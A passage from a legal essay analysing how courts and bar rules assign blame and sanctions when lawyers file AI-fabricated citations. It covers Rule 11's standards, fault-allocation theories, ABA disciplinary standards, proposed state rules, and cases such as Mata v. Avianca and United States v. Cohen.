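The pilots had four minutes and twenty seconds, while a lawyer with a suspicious citation usually has at least an hour and can look it up in one minute. Elish's operators were treated unfairly because they had limited control, but a lawyer who could have checked every citation had nearly complete control over what went into the brief. So a lawyer who cites fabricated authorities isn't fully a moral crumple zone. The term better fits an associate whose firm insists on the tool and allows no time to check it, particularly if the error is a subtle misdescription of a real case and the link to the case works.

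Elish's idea combines two complaints, that the operator gets too much blame and that the people behind the system get too little. Because blame has no fixed total, the second complaint can be right even if the first is wrong. The partner can fully deserve a judge's reprimand while the vendor escapes criticism that it also deserves. Elish points out that US aviation rules still make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, although software now does most of the flying. A lawyer's signature could similarly keep responsibility on the lawyer if courts never consider who else contributed to the error. Elish is writing about public perceptions rather than legal liability, but thinks those perceptions may influence the law.

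### A duty the signer can't delegate

Courts have mostly started by asking who signed the filing. In 1991 the U.S. Supreme Court described the signer's duty under Rule 11 as a "personal, nondelegable responsibility". Signers can delegate the work, but they still answer for the result. According to LawFuel's *The Partner Who Signed the Brief*, two lawyers told Judge Rankin that they hadn't drafted a motion that cited fake cases, and the judge replied that blind reliance on another lawyer can itself violate the rule.

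In the example, then, the partner is responsible for the whole $10,000. This approach is easy to administer, since the judge only has to read the name at the bottom of the page. It also prevents a situation where everyone assumes that someone else has checked. But it ignores how the error came about. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989) held that the rule allowed sanctions against the signer but not the signer's firm, even if the lawyer had signed on the firm's behalf. A 1993 amendment allowed sanctions against firms again. Vendors and developers don't sign anything, so a rule based on signatures gives them no direct reason to improve their products.

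### Liability in proportion to fault

A court can instead divide the loss by how much each person was at fault. The Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947) shows how such a division works. A barge loaded with flour broke loose from a Manhattan pier after a tug's deckhand and another company's harbormaster had adjusted its ropes badly. The barge drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it, and sank. Its attendant had gone ashore the previous afternoon. If he had stayed aboard, he couldn't have stopped the barge from breaking loose, but he could have noticed the leak and called for help from two tugs with pumps.

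Judge Learned Hand separated the collision damage, which had nothing to do with the attendant, from the sinking damage. The two companies whose men had adjusted the ropes each bore half of the collision damage. They and the barge's owner each bore a third of the sinking damage. The attendant was in much the same position as the partner in our example, who didn't create the fake but was supposed to be there to notice it.

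Equal thirds are a crude measure of fault. Under modern comparative fault, a court might assign 50% of the fault to the associate, 30% to the partner and 20% to the vendor, so that they owe $5,000, $3,000 and $2,000. If the vendor can't pay, the opponent is $2,000 short. Joint and several liability avoids this by letting the opponent collect the full $10,000 from the partner, who then has to pursue the others for their shares. In Hand's decision, one company likewise had to pay for the collision damage in full and recover half of it from the other, whose liability might be capped.

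The barge's owner was also the injured party, and it was not compensated for a third of the sinking damage because it had been careless itself. A California appeals court treated an injured opponent similarly in September 2025. The ABA Journal reports that the court fined a lawyer $10,000 for fabricated citations and quotations, but refused to award the other side its legal fees because that side hadn't alerted the court to the fakes.

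### The Learned Hand test

Dividing a loss by fault requires a way to tell who was at fault. Hand suggested one while deciding whether the attendant should have been on board. Let *P* be the probability of an accident, *L* the loss if it happens, and *B* the burden of adequate precautions. Someone who doesn't take the precautions is negligent if

$$B < P \times L$$

Suppose a brief has 20 citations and each has an independent 2% chance of being fabricated. The lawyer can open all the cases and read the cited passages for $500, or $25 a case, and this always catches a fake. One or more fakes will cost other people $10,000 in total. The chance of at least one is

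$$P = 1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 0.33$$

The expected loss is therefore about $3,300, and a lawyer who doesn't spend the $500 is negligent. With a better tool the answer changes:

| Chance that each citation is fabricated | Chance of at least one in 20 | Expected loss | Is a $500 check required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 33% | $3,300 | Yes |
| 0.26% | 5% | $500 | Break-even |
| 0.1% | 2% | $200 | No |

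Even the best GPT-4o release that Liu and colleagues tested had a rate of 1.23%, almost five times the break-even rate. If the rate were 0.1%, the test would require checking only if the loss exceeded about $25,000. The loss might be that large if there is a real chance that the fake ends up in a ruling that other courts follow.

The calculation also depends on the errors being independent, and they may not be. The brief in *Mata* had six fakes. As an extreme case, suppose a tool gets every citation right in 49 briefs out of 50 and makes up every citation in the fiftieth. The average error rate is still 2%, but the chance that a given brief contains any fakes is also only 2%, so the expected loss is $200. The test doesn't require spending $500 to prevent that loss, but it does require spending $25 to open one case, which would expose the whole brief. So the test might excuse a lawyer for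 not opening every case, but not for opening none.

Judges don't usually reason this way about citations. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) quotes an order about a lawyer who argued that a reasonable attorney in his circumstances would have filed the same motion, errors included. The judge replied that everyone must verify their filings before submitting them, and added "Full stop." AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle* quotes the Sixth Circuit as tracing the obligation to verify citations to duties of competence and candor that apply "no matter the tools attorneys use".

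Candor might require a lawyer to check citations even when only 0.1% are fake and the Hand test wouldn't require it, since a false assurance about the inquiry is false however rare fakes are. But Rule 11 requires only a reasonable inquiry. If the Hand test determines what is reasonable, a lawyer with a very reliable tool could sign truthfully without opening the cases. If judges take the signature to mean that somebody has read the cases, that lawyer misleads them. The orders above suggest that judges do take it that way, though a good enough tool could change their expectations.

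### The cheapest preventer

Under the Hand test, courts weigh one precaution at a time, so when several people could have prevented the same loss, a court may find all of them negligent, or none. In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, Calabresi and Melamed (1972) argue that economic efficiency favours putting the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply.

The vendor is the cheapest preventer of fabricated authorities if it has a database of real cases and can spend $2 to confirm that every case in a brief exists. The expected loss from fabricated citations is $3,300 at a 2% fabrication rate and $200 at 0.1%, and the check remains worthwhile until the rate falls to about one citation in 100,000. If the check catches 95% of fakes, it cuts a 2% rate to 0.1%, and the Hand test no longer requires the lawyer to spend $500 looking for the rest, because the remaining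 expected loss is only $200.

The vendor's check doesn't catch real cases that don't support the sentences citing them. Suppose 2% of citations have this fault, with the same $10,000 loss. The vendor would need someone unfamiliar with the dispute to read each case alongside the argument, which might cost $1,500 a brief. The lawyer already knows the argument and can do it for $500. The lawyer is therefore the cheapest preventer of misdescribed authorities.

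A lawyer who opens every cited case to see what it says will also discover, without extra work, which ones don't exist. If all lawyers did this, the $2 the vendor spends on its check would be wasted. But if one lawyer in ten skips the reading, the check prevents an average of about $300 of losses per brief. The check is a cheap precaution against lawyers' predictable carelessness, but it doesn't excuse that carelessness.

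With real tools, it will often be unclear who could prevent fabricated citations at the lowest cost. Calabresi and Melamed suggest that the loss should then fall on whoever can most easily bargain with the others to get the problem fixed. The vendor and the law firm already have a contract and can change the price or add a warranty. The opponent has no dealings with the vendor and usually can't bargain over the other side's research, which is a reason not to leave the loss with the opponent.

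This approach can also make people pay even when they weren't negligent. At a 0.1% rate and with no vendor check available, a lawyer who skips the $500 check isn't negligent under the Hand test, so under a negligence rule the opponent bears the $10,000 loss. Calabresi and Hirschoff preferred a form of strict liability to the Hand test. Under it, the court puts the loss on the party best placed to decide whether the precaution is worth taking, rather than deciding that itself, and that party can then check or pay. Calabresi and Melamed stress that a society may care about the distribution of wealth and other matters of justice as well as efficiency.

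### Whoever profits

Another principle puts the loss on those who gain from the activity, whether or not they could have prevented it. The best argument for it is that it can reduce the total harm even when nobody is negligent. If lawyers file a million briefs with the 0.1% tool and reasonably don't check them, about 20,000 briefs will contain fakes and opponents will lose about $200 million. Under the Hand test, nobody has to compensate them, because nobody was negligent. Making those who profit cover the losses would add about $200 to the cost of each brief, and lawyers who gain less than that from the tool would stop using it.

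This principle may cost law firms more than the technology companies its supporters often have in mind. Suppose the tool saves $1,000 of a lawyer's time on each brief, and the firm pays the vendor $50, of which $5 goes to the model developer. Ignoring the companies' own costs, the firm keeps 95% of the gain, so it would owe $9,500 of the $10,000 loss. The vendor would owe $450 and the developer $50. If the firm bills by the hour, much of the saving may go to the client instead, and the client would then have to pay for a fake citation they had no part in and probably never saw.

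## What court rules and professional codes say about state of mind

When an American lawyer cites a fake case in a court filing, the judge can impose a sanction in the lawsuit itself, and the state's disciplinary body can reprimand, suspend or disbar the lawyer. Both need a rule that covers what the lawyer did, and the rules require different states of mind. Lawyer D, who didn't know that AI tools make up cases, breaks some of these rules but not others.

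### Rule 11, from good faith to reasonable inquiry

Under the original Rule 11 of 1938, a lawyer's signature certified that, to the best of the lawyer's knowledge and belief, there was "good ground" for the pleading, and that it was not filed for delay. *Sanctions Under the New Federal Rule 11* notes that a lawyer could face discipline only for a "wilful violation", and that judges seldom used the rule because its main penalty, striking the pleading, achieved little. Courts asked whether the lawyer had acted in bad faith. D would have been safe because D honestly believed the cases were real, and the reason for that belief didn't matter under the rule.

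The Supreme Court amended Rule 11 in 1983 to require that the signer's belief rest on a reasonable inquiry, so a court could compare the lawyer's conduct with what a reasonable lawyer would have done. *Practice and Procedure under Amended Rule 11 of the Federal Rules* (Roddy and Webb, 1986) quotes the drafters as wanting "to reduce the reluctance of courts to impose sanctions". Judges had to sanction every violation they found, and could make the violator pay the other side's legal fees. Critics said that the amended rule scared lawyers away from novel arguments and produced a great deal of litigation about sanctions.

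The 1993 amendments kept the duty of reasonable inquiry but weakened its enforcement. Judges no longer have to sanction a violation, and a sanction can't exceed what is enough to deter repetition. A party that wants sanctions must serve its motion on the other side and then wait 21 days before filing it. If the other side withdraws or corrects the challenged paper in that time, the party can't file the motion.

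A judge can also start the process unprompted, with a show-cause order. The 21-day period doesn't apply then, but other limits do. Any fine goes to the court, and the rule doesn't let the judge award the opponent its legal fees. If the parties settled before the judge issued the order, the judge can't impose a fine. (Whoever starts the process, the court can't fine a client who has a lawyer for the lawyer's bad law.)

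These limits can leave the opposing party uncompensated. Suppose it spends $10,000 dealing with fake cases. If it serves a motion and the lawyer withdraws the brief 20 days later, it gets no compensation under Rule 11. If it tells the judge instead, and the judge issues a show-cause order, any fine goes to the court. Rodriguez (2026), in *Harboring No Hallucinations*, finds that some judges award fees anyway. One Michigan judge acknowledged that a penalty should ordinarily go to the court, but preferred to give it to the party most directly injured.

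### Whether unprompted sanctions require bad faith

Judges start most Rule 11 proceedings over AI citations, rather than opponents, so what judges must find before imposing sanctions matters a great deal. The text of the rule sets only one test, whether the filer made a reasonable inquiry. But the drafting committee wrote in its notes on the 1993 amendments that judges would ordinarily use show-cause orders only in situations "akin to a contempt of court".

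The Second Circuit's *In re Pennie & Edmonds LLP* (2003) relied on that remark to require bad faith in some of these cases. In a trademark dispute over pasta sauce, the defendants had produced a label and a printer's invoice to show that they had used their design since 1993, but the label had a bar code that didn't exist until at least 1998. They then hired the law firm Pennie & Edmonds. One defendant told the firm that he had submitted the wrong label by accident and that the printer had reconstructed the invoice without his knowledge. The firm had reasons to doubt this and questioned him again, but he stuck to his story, and the firm let him repeat it in an affidavit. The trial judge accepted that the firm had acted in good faith, but thought it couldn't reasonably have believed him, and sanctioned it. Two of the three appeal judges set the sanction aside.

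The majority was mainly concerned that the firm had no grace period. A lawyer who receives a sanctions motion can withdraw the challenged paper, but this firm received its show-cause order long after it could have withdrawn anything. The majority argued that if an honest but unreasonable belief were enough for a sanction, cautious lawyers would hold back evidence that a jury ought to hear and that cross-examination could test.

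That argument is much weaker for fake cases. Doubtful testimony may turn out to be true, so a court can lose good evidence if lawyers are afraid to offer it, but it loses nothing if they are afraid to cite a case that doesn't exist. The majority also left open which test applies if the judge acts early enough for the lawyer to withdraw the paper in response, as a judge who spots a fake in a pending motion usually can.

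Judge Underhill dissented. He pointed out that Rule 11 defines a violation in one part and sets out the procedure for punishing it in another, and that the definition does not depend on who raised the matter. He read the committee's remark as a prediction about when judges would use their power. His reading seems more natural, since a committee that wanted to bring back the test it had dropped in 1983 would probably have put it in the rule.

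No other federal appeals court has expressly adopted the bad-faith test. Rodriguez lists the First, Third, Fifth, Sixth and Tenth Circuits as applying the objective test, and the Fourth, Ninth and Eleventh as requiring conduct "akin to contempt". That phrase could refer to the seriousness of the conduct or to the lawyer's state of mind, so it is hard to tell how careless a lawyer has to be to meet it. The Eleventh Circuit (2003) held that a party's unnecessary motions on the eve of trial were not akin to contempt, though the trial judge thought one of them frivolous.

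D's brief therefore violates Rule 11 in Boston, because a reasonable lawyer would have looked up the cases, but in New York D's honest belief may be a complete defence if the judge raises the matter. In *United States v. Cohen* (2024), a New York judge found that a lawyer who had filed three fake cases had shown "extreme carelessness" at most, and concluded that he could not impose sanctions. The judge said that bad faith is required whenever a court raises sanctions itself, and did not include the limit in *Pennie*.

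### Inherent power and section 1927

Judges can also punish abuse of the court's process without a written rule. In *Chambers v. NASCO* (1991), as the New York City Bar Association (2023) quotes it, the Supreme Court held that a court may use this inherent power to make a party pay legal fees if the party has wilfully disobeyed an order or "acted in bad faith, vexatiously, wantonly, or for oppressive reasons". D has done none of these things. The Second Circuit recognises an exception for lapses that aren't part of representing a client, such as returning late to court, for which negligence can be enough. But filing a brief is part of representing a client, so the exception doesn't apply to D.

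Section 1927 of Title 28 of the U.S. Code lets a court make a lawyer personally pay the extra costs and fees if the lawyer "multiplies the proceedings in any case unreasonably and vexatiously". The Second Circuit also requires a specific finding of bad faith. The statute better fits a lawyer who keeps defending fake cases than one who files them once and apologises. In *Parker v. Costco* (2025), for example, a judge in Washington state fined a lawyer $3,000 under Rule 11, but used section 1927 to compensate the opponent for responding to a motion to strike.

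Judges often cite several of these powers together. A Florida judge relied on Rule 11, inherent power, section 1927 and the local rules to make a lawyer pay $85,567.75 for the work his fake citations had caused across four related cases.

At least in the Second Circuit, then, a court must find bad faith to order compensation for the opponent without a successful Rule 11 motion. This is odd, because compensation is the part of a sanction that least needs a finding of blame.

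### Competence, candor and dishonesty

Professional discipline of lawyers is based on the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which most states have adopted with changes. Three rules matter most here. Rule 1.1 requires a lawyer to represent clients competently. Rule 3.3(a)(1) forbids a lawyer to "knowingly" make a false statement of fact or law to a court or fail to correct a false statement of material fact or law the lawyer made earlier. The Fourth Circuit quotes New York's version of this rule in *In the Matter of Thomas Liotti*. Rule 8.4(c) forbids conduct involving dishonesty, fraud, deceit or misrepresentation.

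In *People v. Baca*, a Colorado disciplinary decision, a lawyer misrepresented his client's immigration status to the court and violated the state's versions of all three rules. By contrast, D breaks Rule 1.1, which doesn't depend on what the lawyer knew, but doesn't break the ban on knowingly making false statements, because D thinks the cases are real. Whether D breaks Rule 8.4(c) is less clear. A false citation is a misrepresentation in the ordinary sense, whatever the lawyer believed, but "misrepresentation" comes at the end of a list of dishonest acts, which suggests that an honest mistake isn't enough.

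In July 2024, the American Bar Association applied its rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. Rovini (2026), in *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era*, summarises the opinion as requiring lawyers to understand what the tools can and can't do, and to verify their output independently before relying on it for a client or a court. D's excuse, "I didn't know it could make up cases", may be a good answer to a charge of lying, but it is awkward under this opinion because D is admitting to not understanding the tool.

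### How silence turns a mistake into a knowing breach

Suppose D files the brief on Monday, and on Wednesday the opponent writes that it can't find three of the cases. D has been careless so far, but not knowingly dishonest. On Thursday D looks up the cases and finds that they don't exist. Rule 3.3(a)(1) now requires D to correct the brief, assuming the cases matter to the argument. If D says nothing, D knowingly breaches the rule.

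If D tried to avoid this by not looking, D would be in the same position as lawyer B, who suspected the cases were fake and chose not to find out. The opponent's letter would be good evidence of D's suspicion.

Rule 11 has a similar effect. A lawyer certifies a paper by signing it and also by "later advocating it". So if D argues from the same brief at a hearing the next week, D certifies the fake cases again, this time knowing they are fake. Rule 11's 21-day withdrawal period doesn't protect D from a candor charge, because Rule 3.3(a)(1) has no grace period. If D learns the truth on Thursday and withdraws the brief nearly three weeks later, D may escape the Rule 11 motion, but the judge will have had a false account of the law all that time.

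Rovini describes *Deutsche Bank v. LeTennier* (2026), a New York foreclosure appeal in which the defendant's opening brief cited six nonexistent cases. When the bank objected, the defence blamed citation and formatting mistakes. Five defence filings contained at least 23 fabricated cases, more than half of them submitted after the objection. The court fined the lawyer $5,000 for the fabrications under a state rule against frivolous filings. It treated fabricated authority as frivolous in itself, so it could have sanctioned the first brief even if the lawyer had believed the cases were real.

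### How the ABA Standards rank the penalties

The Model Rules define violations but don't set the punishment. For that, many states use the American Bar Association's *Standards for Imposing Lawyer Sanctions*, which the Michigan Supreme Court adopted in 2000. A court considers the duty the lawyer violated, the lawyer's state of mind, the actual or potential harm, and any aggravating or mitigating factors. Standards 6.11 to 6.14 give the usual starting points for false statements to a court, and the North Dakota courts' *Violations of Duties Owed to the Legal System* (2001) uses the same wording:

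| Standard | Usual penalty | What the lawyer did | Actual or potential harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.11 | Disbarment | Made a false statement, submitted a false document or improperly withheld material information, intending to deceive the court | Serious injury to a party, or a significant adverse effect on the case |
| 6.12 | Suspension | Knew that someone was submitting false statements or documents or improperly withholding material information, and took no remedial action | Injury to a party, or an adverse effect on the case |
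| 6.13 | Reprimand (public) | Was negligent in determining whether statements or documents were false, or in taking remedial action when someone was withholding material information | Injury to a party, or an adverse effect on the case |
| 6.14 | Admonition (private) | In an isolated instance of neglect, failed to determine whether statements or documents were false, or failed to disclose material information on learning that it was false | Little or none |

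A lawyer who invents cases to deceive the judge faces disbarment if the harm is serious enough. A lawyer who learns the night before the deadline that the cases are fabricated, and files anyway, faces at least suspension. A lawyer who cites fabricated cases through carelessness faces a reprimand or an admonition. These penalties mostly fit the view that deliberate falsification is worse than carelessness.

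The Standards, however, have no separate level for recklessness. They define negligence as a failure "to heed a substantial risk" that falls short of reasonable care. A lawyer can fail to heed a risk by missing it, as lawyer D did, or by seeing it and carrying on, as C did. Both face a reprimand. The Standards define knowledge as "conscious awareness" of the circumstances, so B probably faces a reprimand too, unless the court treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

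This matters a lot for B. A reprimand is embarrassing but lets the lawyer go on practising, while a suspension should generally last at least six months. Washington's high court imposed a six-month suspension in *In re Disciplinary Proceeding Against Dynan* for violations that included false statements to a court. The earlier arguments suggest that a lawyer who suspects a citation is fake and files it unchecked is nearly as blameworthy as one who knows it is fake. If so, the biggest jump in penalty separates two people who deserve similar treatment.

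Correcting the error can matter as much as the original state of mind. Standard 6.12 applies only to a lawyer who knows about the falsehood and takes no remedial action, so D can avoid it by correcting the brief on Thursday. A fake citation may do little damage if the opponent catches it in time, but the Standards also count potential injury, meaning foreseeable harm that would probably have happened without some intervening event.

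### Proposals to change the rules

Rodriguez wants the federal rulemakers to apply the objective test to all Rule 11 sanctions, including those a judge initiates. Rodriguez's historical argument follows Underhill's dissent. The practical argument is that if courts follow *Cohen*, lawyers will regain the "empty-head, pure-heart" defence that the drafters meant to eliminate, and the less a lawyer checks, the easier it will be to claim an honest belief. Rodriguez also relies on deterrence theory, according to which punishment works better when it is more certain, quicker and more severe.

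The draft amendment would also end the 21-day period for papers that cite nonexistent authorities, and let judges award legal fees regardless of who started the proceedings. An academic proposed the amendment, and the rulemakers haven't changed the substance of Rule 11 since 1993.

The argument about the bad-faith test is convincing for fake citations, though deterrence supports it less well than history does. The threat of a fine can influence B and C, who know they are taking a risk. It can't directly influence D, who doesn't see the risk, although news of other lawyers' fines may eventually reach D. Ending the 21-day period is more doubtful. It would help opponents recover their costs, but the period gives lawyers a strong reason to withdraw a brief quickly, because doing so lets them escape sanctions. Under the draft, a judge could take a withdrawal into account but wouldn't have to.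 According to Rodriguez's note, the exception also covers invented quotations and other false statements of law, but the proposed text mentions only "non-existent legal authorities".

Some states have instead changed what a signature means. LawNext's *Florida Supreme Court Tackles AI Hallucinations with New Rule* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the court adopted a rule under which anyone who signs a filing represents that its legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The rule also expressly authorises sanctions. dwlangham's *A Positive Step* (2026) explains that this adds to an older representation that the signer believes in good faith that the filing has grounds. A Florida lawyer who signs a filing therefore promises that the cited cases exist, not merely that he or she believes they do.

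A draft rule from the Texas courts makes the same distinction. The signer would represent that they have checked the whole filing for accuracy and that its citations, quotations and holdings "are not fabricated". The phrase "to the best of the signer's knowledge" appears only in the next paragraph, which covers other matters. The rule was still a proposal when Demir wrote in October 2026.

Taken literally, rules like these go further than Rule 11. Lawyer E checked the cases with a good tool that missed a fake. Under Rule 11, E may have made a reasonable inquiry and done nothing wrong, but in Florida E has made a false representation, however careful the check was. That is close to strict liability, though the judge can still decide that E doesn't deserve a penalty. Such a strict standard is easier to defend for the existence of a case, which is quick to check, than for its holding, which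 careful lawyers can read differently.

The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would add a comment to Rule 3.3, the candor rule, saying that candor includes an obligation to verify that cited authorities exist and are accurate. A second round of public comment closed on August 6, 2026, and in October Demir still described the change as proposed.

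The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts verification under diligence, where a failure looks like carelessness, rather than under candor, where it looks like dishonesty. California's comment would also be hard to reconcile with a rule against *knowingly* making false statements. D doesn't know that the cases are fake, but does know that nobody has checked them. If knowing that is enough to break the rule, the comment turns most unchecked citations into breaches of candor, and so makes a professional rule of the argument that a careless signature is itself a false assurance. If it isn't enough, the comment adds a duty that a lawyer can break without breaking the rule it explains.

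From January 1, 2027, California legislation will bar lawyers from filing any paper containing a citation they haven't personally verified, according to *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026). The law firm Holland & Knight points out that this covers every citation, including those from an associate, a paralegal or an old brief.

### Whether the existing rules are enough

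Many people think lawyers' existing duties are sufficient. Midpage's *Comments on California’s Proposed AI Rule* points out that courts sanctioned lawyers for citing fake, overruled and mischaracterised cases long before ChatGPT. Midpage sells AI tools to lawyers, so it has an interest in rules that don't single out AI. It supports the duty to verify but objects to the mention of AI in the candor comment. In its formal submission, Midpage argues that rule comments should stay neutral about technology because they are hard to amend, while the bar can update its practical guidance as the tools change. Even the State Bar concedes that the current rules "already provide guidance".

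The objection is right about the duty to check. A lawyer who cites three cases without opening any of them has failed to make a reasonable inquiry under the 1983 wording, and a sentence about AI would not change that. Lawyers who skip this check may also overlook a new comment to Rule 3.3.

It is less persuasive about the consequences of breaking that duty. Existing law gives D a possible defence in New York that D wouldn't have in Boston, and may leave an opponent uncompensated because the lawyer withdrew the brief in time. The law professor Jessica Gunder predicted in 2024 that courts wouldn't sanction lawyers for AI fabrications under Rule 11 unless the lawyers had knowingly lied or been deliberately indifferent to obvious facts. Rodriguez has since counted more than forty Rule 11 sanctions for such filings, and many of the judges held that even unintentional reliance on fake cases violates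 the rule. Courts in much of the country can therefore already sanction careless lawyers under Rule 11, and the case for amending it is strongest in the courts that still require bad faith.

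## Court rulings on when carelessness counts as bad faith

Lawyer D's honest ignorance ought to be a good defence in a court that requires bad faith. Its strength depends on what judges mean by "bad faith", and federal judges in New York haven't agreed on that.

### What the lawyers in *Mata* knew

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case because he had sued too late. Steven Schwartz researched and wrote the response. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed it, because Schwartz couldn't practise in that federal court. Castel worked out what each of them knew as the trouble grew:

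| Date in 2023 | Event | Schwartz | LoDuca |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | LoDuca files the response, with the fake cases | Had only ChatGPT's excerpts. May already have searched for one case, *Varghese*, and failed to find it | Had read none of the cases. Knew that Schwartz didn't practise in federal court |
| March 15 | Avianca tells the court that it can't find most of the cases | Read this and, he testified, supposed that the cases were unpublished or hard to get | Passed it to Schwartz unread |
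| April 11 and 12 | Castel orders LoDuca to produce nine decisions | Realised that the judge had looked for them without success | Left the search to Schwartz, and got more time by falsely saying that he was on vacation |
| April 25 | LoDuca swears to an affidavit that Schwartz wrote, attaching eight "decisions" | Knew that he couldn't find the full text of *Varghese*, or another of the cases at all. Didn't mention ChatGPT | Saw that some of the decisions were incomplete. Apparently asked no questions |

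On May 4 Castel ordered LoDuca to explain why he shouldn't face sanctions, and on May 25 Schwartz finally admitted that ChatGPT had produced the cases. He wrote that he had used it to "supplement" his research, but at the hearing on June 8 he conceded that it was all of his research. He also changed his story about asking ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. In May he presented its answer as having misled him, and in June as having confirmed his suspicions.

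Castel ruled on June 22 that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, but he dated it differently for each. He didn't find that Schwartz had acted in bad faith by writing the March response. "Poor and sloppy research", he wrote, would only have been unreasonable. Schwartz's bad faith lay in the April affidavit, because by then he had good reason to think it highly probable that two of the cases didn't exist, and he avoided confirming it. So Schwartz started out much like D and turned into B. (If he had already searched for *Varghese* before March 1, which his testimony leaves open, he was closer to B from the beginning.)

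Castel was harder on LoDuca. He wrote that an inadequate inquiry might be merely unreasonable, but that signing the March response after no inquiry at all was an act of bad faith, especially since LoDuca knew how little experience Schwartz had with federal law. Although LoDuca had trusted a longtime colleague and Schwartz a website he had never used before, LoDuca's signature assured the court that he had made an inquiry, and he knew that he hadn't. Castel cites an earlier case about someone who claimed personal knowledge of wrongdoing by more than sixty defendants. However confused that person was about the facts, he acted in bad faith because he knew he had no such knowledge. Castel's finding of bad faith therefore rests on reasoning close to the argument that a careless signature is a false assurance.

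It is hard to tell how much weight the argument carried, because LoDuca had also lied about his vacation, which is bad faith by any definition. Castel remarks that if the lawyers had told the truth soon after Avianca's March brief or his own April orders, "the record now would look quite different". If LoDuca's signature on March 1 was already in bad faith, no later confession could have changed that. The remark suggests that what the lawyers did after the filing mattered more to Castel than the filing itself, though he may only have meant that he would have been more lenient.

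The two lawyers and their firm jointly owed a single $5,000 penalty. They also had to send the ruling to Mata and to each real judge whom ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion. Castel accepted that they were sincerely embarrassed, had no history of misconduct and hadn't acted for money.

### Carelessness without bad faith

Nine months later, in *United States of America v. Michael Cohen*, Furman (2024) did not punish a lawyer who had also cited cases without looking them up. Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, wanted an early end to his supervised release after prison. Another lawyer, Danya Perry, suggested through Cohen that the motion cite a few cases in which courts had granted such requests. Cohen got three cases from Google's chatbot Bard, which he took for a "super-charged search engine", and emailed them to his own lawyer, David Schwartz (not the Schwartz of *Mata*). Schwartz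 assumed that they came from Perry, whose reputation he trusted, and put them in the motion. Perry later joined the case, couldn't verify the citations, and told the court so.

Furman called Schwartz's conduct "certainly negligent, perhaps even grossly negligent", but did not find bad faith. He believed Schwartz had never imagined the cases could be fake and would have withdrawn them at once if given the chance. He also pointed out that the prosecutors, who had presumably read the motion with some care, hadn't noticed anything wrong either.

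Castel wrote that LoDuca acted in bad faith by signing without any inquiry, so it isn't obvious why Schwartz escaped the same finding. Both men signed papers citing cases they hadn't opened, because they trusted another lawyer. Two differences might justify the result. LoDuca knew of reasons to doubt his colleague's research, whereas Schwartz thought he was relying on a renowned trial lawyer. LoDuca also later misled the judge, whereas Schwartz took responsibility. But Furman doesn't discuss whether Schwartz's signature was itself a false statement about his own work, so the two rulings leave that question open.

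Furman also explains that he believed Cohen because supplying fakes on purpose would have been "downright irrational", since Cohen's lawyer, the prosecutors or the judge would probably have found out. This is strong evidence against deliberate deceit, and it applies to most fabricated citations, because few lies are so easy to expose. It is much weaker evidence against recklessness, because people who take risks generally hope to get away with them.

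In *Park v. Kim* (January 2024), the Second Circuit referred a lawyer, Jae Lee, to its Grievance Panel for failing to check a citation, without deciding whether she had acted in bad faith. The panel can investigate and recommend discipline. Lee had cited a nonexistent case in a reply brief. When the judges asked for a copy, she couldn't produce one and admitted that she had got the case from ChatGPT. According to Legal Newsline's *ChatGPT's mistakes could cost N.Y. lawyer an $8K punishment*, she suggested that the court advise lawyers to be careful with the new technology instead of imposing sanctions. The judges replied that a licensed lawyer doesn't need to be told to make her submissions accurate. NYSBA (2024) quotes their finding that she had made "no inquiry, much less the reasonable inquiry" that Rule 11 requires.

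### Bad faith by definition

Some New York judges have since been stricter. In April 2026, Magistrate Judge Gabriel Gorenstein fined the lawyer Tricia Lindsay $2,500 for two briefs with fabricated citations. Reason's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* gives long extracts from his ruling. Quoting an earlier decision, he wrote that courts in the circuit had repeatedly found that "presenting AI-generated hallucinations as valid caselaw constitutes subjective bad faith".

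Gorenstein had plenty of other evidence against Lindsay. He had ordered her to describe in detail how she wrote the briefs, and she replied with an account of her "typical" process, in which she checks every citation by hand. He found this obviously false here, because checking by hand would have exposed the fakes at once. She blamed "established" research platforms without at first naming one. After his first show-cause order, she filed two more papers with fabricated citations, one in the Second Circuit. A judge could find bad faith on these facts under any test, so Gorenstein didn't need the general statement to reach his result.

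The same is true of *Flycatcher*, another New York case. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* recounts that the lawyer put more false citations into his response to the judge's show-cause order and argued that "only" 14 of 60 cases were hallucinations. A federal case in Albany tests the strict line more clearly. Mealey's *Lawyer Hit With $1,500 Sanction Over Fabricated Cites* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the judge fined a lawyer $1,500 for failing to ensure that his brief contained no fabricated citations, which the judge held to be bad faith.

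The strict line may be a rule of thumb about evidence or a definition of bad faith. If it is a rule of thumb, a judge can infer bad faith unless the lawyer has a good explanation, because lawyers who file fake citations nearly always turn out to have known that they hadn't checked them. Schwartz's explanation in *Cohen* could then still succeed. If it is a definition, filing the fake citation is itself bad faith, so no explanation would help, and Furman decided *Cohen* wrongly.

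The first reading is much easier to defend. It preserves what is right in the false-assurance argument, that D usually does know nobody opened the cases, and it still allows for lawyer E, who did check. The second reading keeps the words "bad faith" but removes the requirement, since a court would then sanction careless and dishonest lawyers on the same grounds. A judge who thinks careless lawyers deserve a fine can say openly that the bad-faith test is wrong, as Underhill did in his dissent in *Pennie*. A trial judge in New York has to follow the majority in that case, which makes stretching the term more tempting. Calling all careless lawyers dishonest can also harm D, because a disciplinary body that reads "bad faith" in a ruling may take it to mean that D lied.

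### What the lawyer in *Fivehouse* knew

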